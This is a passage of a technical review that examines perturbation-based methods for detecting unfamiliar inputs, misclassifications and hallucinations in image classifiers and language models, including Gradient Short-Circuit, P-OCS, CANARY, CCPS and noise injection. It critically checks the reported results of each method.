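| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.73 / 92.46 | 80.13 / 74.36 | 88.73 / 67.25 |
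| ODIN | 24.57 / 93.71 | 58.14 / 84.49 | 83.81 / 73.23 |
| Energy score, unedited features | 26.55 / 94.57 | 68.45 / 81.19 | 83.75 / 73.23 |
| ConjNorm | 13.92 / 97.15 | 28.27 / 92.50 | 78.05 / 78.35 |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | 7.91 / 98.02 | 23.15 / 93.62 | 75.51 / 79.89 |

The energy row is the fairest baseline because it uses the same score without the deletion. On CIFAR-100, the deletion cut FPR@95 by 45 points for the usual unfamiliar images but by only 8 for similar ones. The detector still accepted three-quarters of the similar images.

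On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the method's FPR@95 averages 24.9% over four datasets, compared with 29.9% for ConjNorm and 73.5% for MSP. These comparisons need checking because six of the baselines have exactly the same results and standard deviations for ResNet-50 as for MobileNetV2, which is not credible for two different networks.

Gu and colleagues also tested which features matter. On CIFAR-100, deleting the 5% of features with the largest gradients gave an FPR@95 of 25.75%, although the main comparison lists 23.15% for the same settings. Deleting a random 5% gave 45.32%, and deleting the 5% with the smallest gradients gave 62.18%. This supports choosing features by gradient. But a random deletion removes only about 5% of a logit on average, so it is hard to see why it would improve so much on the unedited energy score.

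The description of the method also leaves an important detail unclear. If the output layer is linear, the gradient of $z_c$ is simply the weight vector of class $c$, which is the same for every image with that predicted class. A lookup table could then replace the backward pass, and the estimate in step 4 would be exact. Gu and colleagues make the deletion at the penultimate layer, but several of their measurements do not fit a linear layer above it:

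- The first-order estimate changed the energy score by 0.06 on average for familiar images and 0.10 for unfamiliar ones, when the error should be zero.
- Deleting the features in three rounds, with new gradients each time, lowered FPR@95 from 25.75% to 19.92%. With a linear layer, the rounds would delete the same features as a single step unless the predicted class changed.
- Avoiding a second forward pass cut the computation from 4.01 to 2.10 times that of MSP, although repeating one linear layer costs almost nothing.

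They may have edited the features before a final pooling or activation step. Anyone reimplementing the method needs to know whether they did, because step 4 requires the gradients of all the logits, and when nonlinear layers follow the edit, one backward pass gives the gradient of only one logit.

The same issue affects their evidence that the network relies on fewer features for unfamiliar images. On a ResNet-50, the 50 largest gradient components made up 41% of the total for photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and 26% for ImageNet photographs. With a linear output layer, this difference could only come from which classes the network assigned to the images.

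### P-OCS measures the length of a residual

P-OCS, which Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced in the preprint *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The detector works as follows:

1. Collect the feature vectors of familiar images, subtract their mean, and find the $k$ main directions of variation.
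2. For a new image, subtract the same mean from its features and remove the part that lies along the main directions. The remainder is the residual $r$.
3. Multiply $r$ by a random matrix $A = [(1-\varepsilon)I + \varepsilon Q]D$. Here $Q$ is a random rotation (it may include a reflection), $D$ scales each component by a random factor, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the rotation.
4. Score the image by the displacement $\|Ar - r\|$. A larger score means that the image is more likely to be unfamiliar.

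The detector can repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random matrices and add up the displacements. The score depends only on $r$ and the random matrices. The detector never passes the changed features to the classifier, so the score does not measure how the network responds to them.

Suppose that $Q$ is uniformly random and independent of $D$, and that the scaling factors are independent draws with mean $a$ and mean square $b$. A uniform rotation is equally likely to turn a vector in any direction, so the terms that contain $Q$ only once average to zero. What remains is

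$$\mathbb{E}\|Ar-r\|^2 = \kappa\,\|r\|^2, \qquad \kappa = 1 - 2(1-\varepsilon)a + \left[(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2\right]b$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the same for every image, so ranking images by expected squared displacement gives the same order as ranking them by residual length. Without scaling, $\kappa$ is $2\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a residual of length 3 has a typical displacement of 0.42, and one of length 6 has 0.85. With about 1,000 residual directions, the displacement for a given length varies by only about 1.5% between draws. The perturbation thus adds a little noise to the residual length, which the detector could compute directly. Extra rounds only multiply the typical displacement by another constant.

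Researchers were already using the length of the residual to detect unfamiliar images. *ViM* (2022) rescales this length, treats it as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class, and uses that class's softmax probability as the score. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that, without any perturbation, unfamiliar images tend to have longer residuals on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

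The residual's length may not be the best score to compute from it. *MaRS* (2026) reports that, on medical images, over 90% of the residual's variance lay in fewer than a third of its components, and that unfamiliar images stood out more in the remaining components. A Mahalanobis score, which gives more weight to directions where familiar images vary little, beat plain length. P-OCS weights every residual direction equally when its rotation is uniform and its scaling is identically distributed.

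### The perfect score on skin images

Huang, Deng and colleagues used a ConvNeXt network and a collection of skin images, and report an AUROC of 100% and an FPR@95 of zero after one round. They do not name the collection or describe the unfamiliar images. Features from four earlier points in the network gave AUROCs of only 64% to 88%.

Perfect separation can have an uninteresting cause, such as a difference in cameras or cropping. It can also happen if the familiar test images include those used to find the main directions. Once the mean is subtracted, 500 images span at most 499 directions. If $k$ is 499 or more, they have residuals of exactly zero, and almost any new image scores higher. The preprint does not specify $k$ or whether the two sets of images were separate.

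With zero rounds of perturbation, the published score is an empty sum, equal to zero for every image, which would give an AUROC of 50%. The reported AUROC is 99.77%, so it must come from some other score. It is also incompatible with the FPR@95 of 42.04% reported beside it. If 42.04% of unfamiliar images score as more familiar than the lowest 5% of familiar ones, at least $0.4204 \times 0.05 = 2.1\%$ of pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC cannot exceed 97.9%. If the unexplained score is the length of the residual, one round of perturbation should barely change the result, yet FPR@95 falls from 42.04% to zero.

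The comparison covers only three other detectors, which combine ReAct, a method that caps unusually large activations, with MSP, the energy score or a Mahalanobis distance. It omits ViM and plain residual length. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and Huang, Deng and colleagues do not mention retraining it on skin images. If they did not retrain it, the MSP baseline measures confidence in labels such as animals and household objects. They also report that P-OCS had the best results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, but against the same three baselines.

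An independent replication would need to name a dataset, use separate images for fitting and testing, and specify $k$, $\varepsilon$ and the distribution of the scaling factors. The choice of $k$ could matter a lot. Shin and Kim found that varying the number of directions removed changed the AUROC of a plain residual length by 1.4 to 15.1 points, depending on the network, although they were detecting wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar images. *In or Out?* (2023) follows ViM's recommendation of 1,000 main directions for feature vectors with at least 2,048 components. Above all, P-OCS would have to outperform the length of the same residual on the same images, over many random draws.

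### CANARY uses the residual without perturbing it

Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, also removes the main directions, but it looks for wrong predictions. It takes these steps:

1. Fit PCA to the features of correctly classified training images, and remove the top 512 directions (fewer for small feature vectors).
2. Measure the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th-nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
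3. Convert this distance to $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert MSP to $s_m$, its percentile among the same images.
4. Combine them as $S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$, with $w$ chosen on ordinary validation images.

If the distance is larger than every validation distance, $s_r$ is zero and its logarithm is undefined. This is likely under distribution shift, so an implementation needs a small minimum value for $s_r$.

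In a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 independent directions leave MSP unchanged to first order. A detector that uses the features could therefore add information, but Shin and Kim found that even a large improvement in such a detector can add little to MSP. On that network, comparing residuals with the predicted class instead of all classes raised AUROC by 5.6 points when the residual score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with MSP. They attribute this to the output layer, which already uses the features that separate the classes.

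The tests of CANARY used five ImageNet networks and 77 sets of shifted images per network. Seventy-five of these sets each use one type of corruption, such as noise or blur, at one strength. The other two are ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet objects. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong predictions, in per cent. SIRC combines the softmax output with the length of the residual, so it is close to a combination of P-OCS and MSP.

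| Network | Weight on MSP ($w$) | MSP | SIRC | CANARY | CANARY's gain over MSP on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 85.37 | 84.71 | 85.45 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 83.89 | 84.07 | 84.01 | 0.62 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 82.98 | 83.16 | 83.77 | 1.91 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 85.31 | 85.33 | 85.76 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 83.18 | 83.17 | 84.06 | 2.80 |

CANARY's AUROC was at least as good as MSP's in 379 of the 385 tests and never fell more than 0.02 points below it. SIRC matched or beat MSP in only 215 tests and fell as much as 3.9 points below it. CANARY's consistency is valuable, but its average gains are all below one point. The evidence for that consistency also comes mostly from artificial corruptions, which make up 375 of the tests.

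CANARY's gain was generally larger where MSP was weaker. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training had MSP AUROCs of 87.83% and 86.51% on ordinary images, and CANARY improved their results on shifted images by 0.08 and 0.42 points, respectively. CANARY cannot detect an error if the image's features look typical of the wrong class, as with the lorry that looked like a ship because of its blue background.

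### What a feature perturbation has to beat

An unperturbed residual can also improve on MSP, so improving on MSP is not enough to show that perturbing helps. Whether P-OCS or Gradient Short-Circuit is redundant for detecting unfamiliar images remains untested here, because CANARY was tested on detecting wrong predictions. A direct test would first combine MSP with an unperturbed residual score, such as CANARY's, and then add the response to the perturbation. Only the further improvement on separate test images would be evidence for perturbing.

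The improvement would also have to justify the extra time and memory. On a desktop graphics card, CANARY adds about 50 microseconds per image, or less than 2 microseconds per image in batches, and its stored residuals take about 0.6 GB for ViT-B/16. Gradient Short-Circuit roughly doubles the time for a single image.

A perturbation is more likely to reveal something new if it then passes through nonlinear layers, but the evidence doesn't yet favour perturbing an earlier layer. When Gu and colleagues deleted features in the second or third block of a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, FPR@95 was 35.21% and 29.42% respectively, compared with 23.15% when they deleted features at the penultimate layer. Deleting features in both the second block and the penultimate layer lowered it only to 22.04%.

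## Perturbing a language model's final hidden state along the gradient

Like an image classifier, a language model ends in a linear output layer that takes the final hidden state as input. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) presents CCPS, a detector that pushes this state in the direction that makes the chosen token less likely. CCPS then computes 75 numbers for each token, from which a small trained network estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

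### From hidden state to confidence score

The language model's own weights stay fixed. CCPS processes an answer in six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the answer, and record the final hidden state $h$ that produced each answer token $t$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss $-\log p_t$ with respect to $h$. This is the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest.
3. Divide the gradient by its length, which gives a direction $d$ of length 1.
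4. Move the state to $h + \epsilon d$ for $\epsilon$ = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and apply the output layer each time to get new logits.
5. Compute the 75 features from the original and perturbed states and logits.
6. Pass the features of all the answer's tokens to the trained network, which returns the confidence score.

The five distances are the same for every model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues stop at 20 because the output of all their models began to degrade into "gibberish" at about that distance, and they use five steps to limit the computation.

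CCPS perturbs the final hidden state of each token separately and leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. The model never continues writing from a perturbed state, so the features measure how stable each token choice is, but not whether a different choice would have changed the meaning. For example, changing the first word of an answer from "The" to "Its" may be harmless. The trained network has to learn from labelled answers which kinds of instability matter.

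A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the network receives one set of 75 features. It is fully connected and has 9,542 trainable parameters. For longer answers, two convolutional layers slide along the sequence, so each of their outputs depends on five neighbouring tokens. A pooling step then keeps the highest value of each output. This version has about 22,000 parameters.

Training has two stages of 5,000 steps. The first uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the network's internal vectors for correct answers together and pushes those for wrong answers away. The second uses cross-entropy on the labels "correct" and "wrong". As published, the contrastive loss pairs a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. But the training data appear to contain only one answer per question from each model, so a reimplementation would have to pair answers to different questions.

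### The features

These are the main features:

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens |
| Logit margin | The difference between the two highest logits |
| Gradient length | The length of the gradient before step 3 normalises it |
| Flip distance | The smallest distance along $d$ at which the top token changes |
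| Perturbation integral | The drop in $\log p_t$, added up over the five steps and normalised |
| KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence | Two measures of how much the output distribution after a step differs from the original |
| Top-token change | 1 if a step changes the top token, 0 otherwise |

Twelve of the 75 features describe the hidden state before perturbation. Three more are the gradient length, flip distance and perturbation integral. The other 60 come from 15 quantities, including the entropy and logit margin again, that CCPS measures after each of the five steps. It records the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each quantity across the steps.

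Four of these 60 features contain no information because they have the same values for every token, apart from rounding errors and the rare case of a zero gradient. They summarise the distances between the original and perturbed hidden states, which are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 because $d$ has length 1.

The definition of the flip distance does not specify how finely CCPS searches for it. If CCPS checks only the five distances in step 4, the flip distance can take only five values, plus one for tokens that never flip. An implementer can instead calculate the flip distance exactly.

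### The gradient for a linear output layer

Let the logits be $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The loss for the chosen token is $-z_t + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and its gradient is

$$J = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_t = \sum_{k \neq t} p_k\,(w_k - w_t)$$

The perturbation therefore moves the state away from the chosen token's weight vector and towards an average of the rivals' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Writing $q_k = p_k/(1-p_t)$ for each rival's share of the remaining probability gives

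$$J = (1-p_t)\sum_{k\neq t} q_k\,(w_k - w_t)$$

The factor $1-p_t$ makes the gradient short when $p_t$ is close to 1, so the gradient's length partly duplicates the token's probability. Step 3 removes this factor, so a 60% token and a 99% token get the same direction $d$ if the other tokens share the remaining probability in the same proportions.

Along $d$, the gap between the chosen token and rival $k$ shrinks at a constant rate:

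$$g_k(\epsilon) = g_k(0) - \epsilon s_k, \qquad s_k = (w_k - w_t)\cdot d$$

Each competing token $k$ with a positive $s_k$ overtakes the chosen token at $\epsilon_k = g_k(0)/s_k$, the initial gap divided by the slope. The flip distance is the smallest $\epsilon_k$.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" and the only close alternatives are "Lyon" and "Nice". "Lyon" trails "Paris" by 2 and closes the gap by 0.5 per unit of distance, so it overtakes "Paris" at a distance of 4. "Nice" trails by 3 but closes the gap by 1.0 per unit, so it overtakes at 3. The flip distance is therefore 3, and the new top token is "Nice", although "Lyon" was originally second.

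| Distance | "Paris" minus "Lyon" | "Paris" minus "Nice" | Probability of "Paris" | Margin between the top two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 84.4% | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 21.2% | 1 |
| 8 | −2 | −5 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 20 | −8 | −17 | below 0.001% | 9 |

A detector that checks only the five fixed distances would record a flip at 4.

The gradient is not the shortest route to a different token, because it averages over the rival tokens. If the two weight differences in the example are at right angles, the rates of 0.5 and 1.0 imply that their lengths are 0.66 and 1.54. Moving straight towards "Nice" would then change the answer at a distance of $3/1.54 = 1.95$ instead of 3. With a linear output layer, the shortest distance is the smallest value of $g_k/\|w_k - w_t\|$ over rival tokens $k$, which an implementer can compute without taking any steps. This distance would be a natural feature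 to compare with the flip distance.

Because the output layer is linear, steps 2 and 4 also need less computation. If $W$ is the matrix of output weights, the new logits are $z + \epsilon W d$, so multiplying $d$ by $W$ once gives the logits at every distance. CCPS as published applies the output layer five times. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 features and 128,256 tokens, each application takes about 525 million multiplications, and five take about a third as many as running the whole model for one token. The formula for $J$ also replaces backpropagation with one more multiplication by $W$.

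### Before or after the final normalisation

Llama, Qwen and Mistral models rescale the last layer's output with RMSNorm before it reaches the output layer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't mention this step, and their formulas apply the output layer directly to the final hidden state. This gives the model's real logits only if the state is taken after RMSNorm, or if their term for the output layer includes RMSNorm. The first is more likely, because the software library they used normally returns the last hidden state of these models after normalisation.

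The rule for the flip distance works both before and after RMSNorm, provided that the output layer has no offsets $b_k$, because RMSNorm divides the whole vector by one positive number and so doesn't change which logit is highest. But the fixed distances have different meanings in the two cases. In a model with 4,096 features, RMSNorm scales every state to a length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ before applying learned multipliers. Ignoring those multipliers, a step of 20 is about a third of the state's length. Before RMSNorm, the length varies from token to token, so a step of 20 could be a large change for one token and a small one for another. A reimplementation should at least check that a step of zero reproduces the model's own logits.

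### The tests on MMLU

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. For each model and answer format, they trained CCPS on about 18,600 answers to questions from 16 public datasets. They tested it on different questions, using 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects from MMLU and 12,032 harder ones in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. Both had a multiple-choice version in which the model answered with one letter. MMLU also had an open-ended version without the options, in which answers could be up to 30 tokens long and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each answer matched the reference.

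The two main competitors are LitCab and Calibration-Tuning. LitCab trains an extra layer that adjusts the logits and uses the adjusted probability of the answer as its score. Calibration-Tuning fine-tunes the language model to predict whether its own answer is correct. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over subjects, for CCPS / LitCab / Calibration-Tuning.

| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | MMLU, open-ended |
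|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 / 77.1 / 62.8 | 67.9 / 63.6 / 57.3 | 69.3 / 66.0 / 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.6 / 65.3 / 64.8 | 74.0 / 68.0 / 56.6 | 66.6 / 62.5 / 69.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 83.3 / 78.2 / 56.5 | 77.2 / 60.1 / 54.3 | 71.4 / 66.4 / 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.8 / 67.2 / 51.6 | 77.8 / 70.3 / 49.9 | 66.4 / 62.3 / 56.3 |

CCPS beat the better competitor by an average of about 9 points on each multiple-choice test, but by less than 1 point on open-ended answers, where it lost to Calibration-Tuning on the two smallest models. On Llama's multiple-choice answers, it only tied with LitCab, which doesn't perturb anything.

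The largest leads on multiple-choice MMLU are on the two Qwen models, where LitCab's results look unreliable. The square of the ECE cannot exceed the Brier score when both are computed from the same scores. For Qwen2.5-14B, LitCab's ECE is 45.6%, so its Brier score should be at least 20.8%, but it is reported as 20.0%. For Qwen2.5-32B, it should be at least 18.7% but is reported as 15.9%. Either some of these numbers are wrong or the two metrics were computed from different scores. The lead of 81.6 to 65.3 on Qwen2.5-14B therefore needs independent confirmation.

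The evidence for better calibration is stronger. CCPS had an ECE between 4.2% and 8.7% in all 12 tests, always lower than LitCab's and Calibration-Tuning's. Its ECE stayed low even when the error rate changed a lot. Llama answered 67.8% of the multiple-choice training questions correctly but only 34.4% of MMLU-Pro, and CCPS still had an ECE of 4.5%. A score based only on Llama's accuracy on the training questions would have been about 33 points too high.

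Part of the remaining ECE on MMLU may be noise, because it was calculated separately for each subject and some subjects have only 100 questions. If a perfectly calibrated detector scored 100 answers at 80% each, chance alone would typically make the observed accuracy differ from 80% by about 3 points. Every MMLU-Pro subject has at least 381 questions, which could help explain why CCPS had a lower ECE on the harder test.

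For open-ended answers, CCPS's scores were well calibrated but not very informative. Its Brier score was between 20.2% and 23.3%, while a detector that gave every answer a 50% chance of being correct would get 25%.

The paper's abstract also reports an average gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy. CCPS never changes an answer, so this must be the detectors' accuracy in classifying answers as correct or wrong. An appendix defines it as the share of the language model's answers that are correct, but that share would be the same for every detector. Class imbalance can make a detector look better on this measure than it is. Llama got about 70% of the open-ended questions wrong, so a detector that called every answer wrong would be about 70% accurate, roughly the same as CCPS (69.5%).

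### Why the static probes did so badly

The appendix compares CCPS with probes that use hidden states without perturbing them. SAPLMA trains a network with three hidden layers on the hidden state from one layer of the language model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried it on a middle, an upper-middle and the final layer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", trains a linear classifier on the hidden state just before the model starts its answer.

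In all 36 combinations of layer, model and test, SAPLMA's AUROC was between 49.3% and 50.6%, which is no better than guessing. P(IK) was also close to 50% except on Mistral, where it reached 56.3% on multiple-choice MMLU. At first sight, this suggests that perturbing the final state reveals information that reading the state directly does not.

But the probes seem to have learned nothing. For Qwen2.5-32B on multiple-choice MMLU, all three versions of SAPLMA had an accuracy of 82.3%, about what a detector would get by calling every answer correct. The same behaviour would explain their accuracy of 42.8% on Qwen2.5-14B's open-ended answers, since about 45% of those answers were correct. Hidden-state probes can transfer poorly to new questions, but results this close to 50% on every model and layer could also come from unsuitable training settings. All the methods used the same learning rate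 and weight decay. The baselines kept their published architectures, while CCPS's architecture was chosen by a separate search.

### Does the perturbation add anything?

The preprint doesn't report retraining the CCPS network on the 12 unperturbed features alone, which would directly show how much the other features help. It also doesn't include MSP, the unmodified probability of the answer, as a baseline, although it is the obvious comparison for a one-letter answer. LitCab is the closest baseline, but its extra training could make the probability worse as well as better.

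Khanmohammadi and colleagues use SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its input features, to argue for the perturbation. The entropy of the original output, which requires no perturbation, was important on every model and dataset, but several features that depend on the perturbation also ranked high. A larger flip distance raised the confidence score, and a larger logit margin after the perturbation also raised it in many cases.

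SHAP can rank two features highly when they contain nearly the same information, even though removing one would barely affect the network's predictions. The flip distance and the original logit margin are likely to overlap in this way because the flip distance is a logit gap divided by a slope. The published SHAP plots also show how closely each feature's value correlates with its contribution, which indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

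The margin after perturbation compares whichever two tokens then rank highest, and these need not include the original answer. This also makes it harder to interpret than Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest when they take a large margin as a sign that the model stays decisive under stress. In the example with "Paris", the margin grows from 1 at a distance of 4 to 9 at a distance of 20, but at 20 it measures the lead of "Nice" over "Lyon".

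As with image classifiers, the linear output layer is another reason to doubt that the perturbation helps, because the original logits and the fixed weights already determine all the perturbed logits. The perturbation can still be useful because it adds information about how similar the tokens' weight vectors are, which a network with 9,542 parameters could hardly learn from 18,650 examples.

For multiple-choice answers, even this may add little. If nearly all of the remaining probability belongs to one rival letter, $d$ points straight towards that letter's weight vector, and that rival takes over at

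$$\epsilon_k = \frac{g_k}{\|w_k - w_t\|}$$

The denominator is the same whenever the same two letters compete. Four options form only six pairs, so the flip distance would be close to the original gap divided by one of six constants. This is almost the two-class case, in which the flip distance ranks predictions exactly as confidence does, so a good multiple-choice result is weak evidence that the perturbation helps unless a network trained on the original letter logits does worse.

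A fair test would compare three networks with the same training labels and tuning budget. The first would use the 12 unperturbed features, the second would add the largest original logits, and the third would add the perturbed features. Only an improvement by the third network over the second would be evidence that perturbing helps. The experiments ran in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds probabilities above about 99.8% to 1. This rounding could weaken the unperturbed baseline, as it did for MSP in image classifiers, so the test should compute the softmax in a more precise format.

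### Results on vision-language models

Two papers from 2026 used CCPS as a baseline for new methods. One of them, *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), is by largely the same team as CCPS and tested confidence scores for five vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The detectors were trained on 20,000 questions from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Of the 30,514 test questions, 41% came from a separate part of GQA and the rest from six other collections, including medical images and financial charts.

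CCPS did worse than the static probes on average, the reverse of the 2025 result:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | 76.6% | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| SAPLMA | 72.9% | 12.2% | 21.3% |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 65.6% | 27.5% | 29.8% |
| CCPS | 63.1% | 15.3% | 27.2% |

CCPS's results varied widely between models. Its AUROC was 72.9% on LLaVA-NeXT-13B, slightly above SAPLMA's 72.5%. On Qwen3-VL-8B it was only 44.9%, which means CCPS ranked wrong answers above correct ones slightly more often than not.

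P(IK) had an advantage because Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched for its best architecture but kept the published one for CCPS. SAPLMA also kept its published configuration, yet it beat CCPS by almost 10 points. The two studies differ in their models, questions and training procedure, so we can't tell from the second exactly what went wrong with the probes in the first. But the second study shows that static probes can work well on final answers from large models, and that the near-50% results from 2025 are not the best such probes can do.

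BICR, the new method in the 2026 paper, also uses a perturbation, but only during training. It records the hidden state for the real image and for a black image of the same size. For questions that the model answered correctly, the training loss penalises the probe unless its confidence with the real image exceeds its confidence with the black one by a set margin. Removing the comparison with the black image lowered BICR's average AUROC from 78.6% to 75.3%; CCPS lacks an ablation of this kind.

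### Results on steering with CORAL

The other paper, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, comes from an independent group. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) train a probe to correct a model's answer probabilities in multiple-choice tests. They compare this method with CCPS and with the unmodified probabilities on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B.

When the training and test questions came from the same collections, CCPS had a better Brier score than the unmodified probabilities in eight of nine comparisons. On MMLU with Mistral-7B, it lowered the Brier score from 22.6% to 19.0% and the ECE from 18.5% to 8.4%.

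On four collections that the detectors had not trained on, CCPS had a worse Brier score in 10 of 12 comparisons. With Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its ECE was 24.6%, compared with 8.6% for the unmodified probabilities. The worst result was with DeepSeek-7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. CCPS raised the ECE from 29.5% to 59.4%, although it improved calibration for the other two models on the same test. These results differ from the low ECE that CCPS had on MMLU-Pro after training on other question sets, possibly because the original training data covered 16 datasets and so gave the detector a wider range of questions.

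Implementation differences could also explain part of the gap. The formula Miao and colleagues print steps along the gradient of $\log p_t$ instead of $-\log p_t$. If their code follows that formula, the perturbation initially makes the chosen token more likely, so the top token would usually stay the same at small distances and the perturbation integral would be close to zero. They also use eight distances from 0.01 to 20 instead of the original five. Their tables also list slightly different accuracies for CCPS and the unmodified model, although CCPS as published does not change answers.

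The comparison is therefore better evidence about this version of CCPS than about the original. It also doesn't include AUROC, so we can't tell whether CCPS still ranked correct answers above wrong ones when its probabilities were badly calibrated.

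## Random and learned perturbations inside language models

CCPS perturbs only the final hidden state, just before the linear output layer. Three other methods intervene earlier in the language model. Noise injection randomly changes activations while the model generates several answers. Sample-Specific Prompting (SSP) inserts a learned prompt after the answer and measures how far an internal representation moves. Lyapunov Probes use perturbed hidden states to train a probe.

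### Noise injection

A common way to detect false answers is to ask a language model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. They can differ because the model draws each token at random. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, argue that this is not the best way to draw the answers, because it ignores uncertainty about the model itself. Their method, published at ICLR 2026, adds a second source of randomness:

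1. Choose a group of layers and a range for the noise.
2. Draw uniform random noise and add it to the feed-forward (MLP) activations in those layers.
3. Sample an answer in the usual way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ answers, and compute their entropy.

If $f_a$ is the share of the $K$ answers that equal $a$, the answer entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a f_a \ln f_a$$

The measure is zero when all the answers agree, and a higher value means the answer is less reliable. Suppose a model answers two arithmetic problems ten times each, and its most frequent answer is right for the first and wrong for the second.

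| Problem | Answers without noise | Entropy | Answers with noise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 8 and 2 | 0.50 | 8 and 2 | 0.50 |
| Second (wrong) | 8 and 2 | 0.50 | 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |

Ordinary sampling can't distinguish the two problems, but sampling with noise can. The noise would not help if it spread out the answers to both problems equally. (Anyone reusing a published threshold should check the base of the logarithm. An entropy of 0.275 in one of Liu and colleagues' examples is in base 10, which is about 0.63 in the natural-log units used here.)

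### The Bayesian reading

Adding a constant to an activation has the same effect as changing one of the network's offsets, so each noise draw produces a slightly different model. If $\omega$ stands for the weights and $q(\omega)$ for the distribution that the noise creates around the trained weights, the answers come from the average of many models:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, q(\omega)\, d\omega$$

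For this reading to hold, the noise should stay the same throughout an answer, because a model's weights do not change from one token to the next.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and which more training data can reduce. The entropy of the averaged prediction contains both:

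$$H[\bar p] = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H[p_\omega]\big] + I(y;\omega)$$

The first term is the average uncertainty within each model, and the second is the disagreement between models. Suppose noise creates two equally likely models. One gives the answer 12 with a probability of 90% and 15 with 10%, and the other does the reverse. The averaged prediction is 50% for each answer, with an entropy of 0.693. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the remaining 0.368 is disagreement between the models. On another question, both models might give each answer a probability of 50%. The total would again be 0.693, but all of it would come from uncertainty within each model.

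Answer entropy measures total uncertainty, so it cannot tell these two questions apart. To separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, a tester would have to sample several answers for each noise draw, which multiplies the computation. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) argues that most existing detectors mainly measure aleatoric or total uncertainty, and proposes substitutes for epistemic uncertainty that need only one forward pass.

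The Bayesian reading is also only approximate. A true Bayesian posterior would give more weight to models that explain the training data well, whereas uniform noise gives equal weight to every model within a range that the tester chooses. The formula therefore explains why noise might help, but testing is needed to confirm that it does.

### Gains and limits of noise

Liu and colleagues compared the entropy of answers sampled from several language models with and without noise. Adding noise raised AUROC most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points depending on the model. The gain was 1.0 to 3.0 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and 0.0 to 1.9 points on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

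The length of the reasoning may explain this order. A solution to a mathematics problem has several steps, so a small change early in the solution can lead to a different final number, whereas a trivia answer is only a few words long. The gains are modest, but they require little extra computation because a detector based on disagreement has to generate several answers anyway.

Liu and colleagues perturb the upper layers. The noise has to be strong enough to change some answers but weak enough that the model can still answer, and this range differs greatly between models. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Gaussian noise models tolerate in the attention and MLP outputs of every layer. The highest tested standard deviation at which Mistral-Small-24B still answered at least 95% of very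 easy questions correctly was 0.004. For Qwen3-32B it was 0.22, 55 times as high. A noise setting copied from one model to another could therefore have no effect or ruin every answer.

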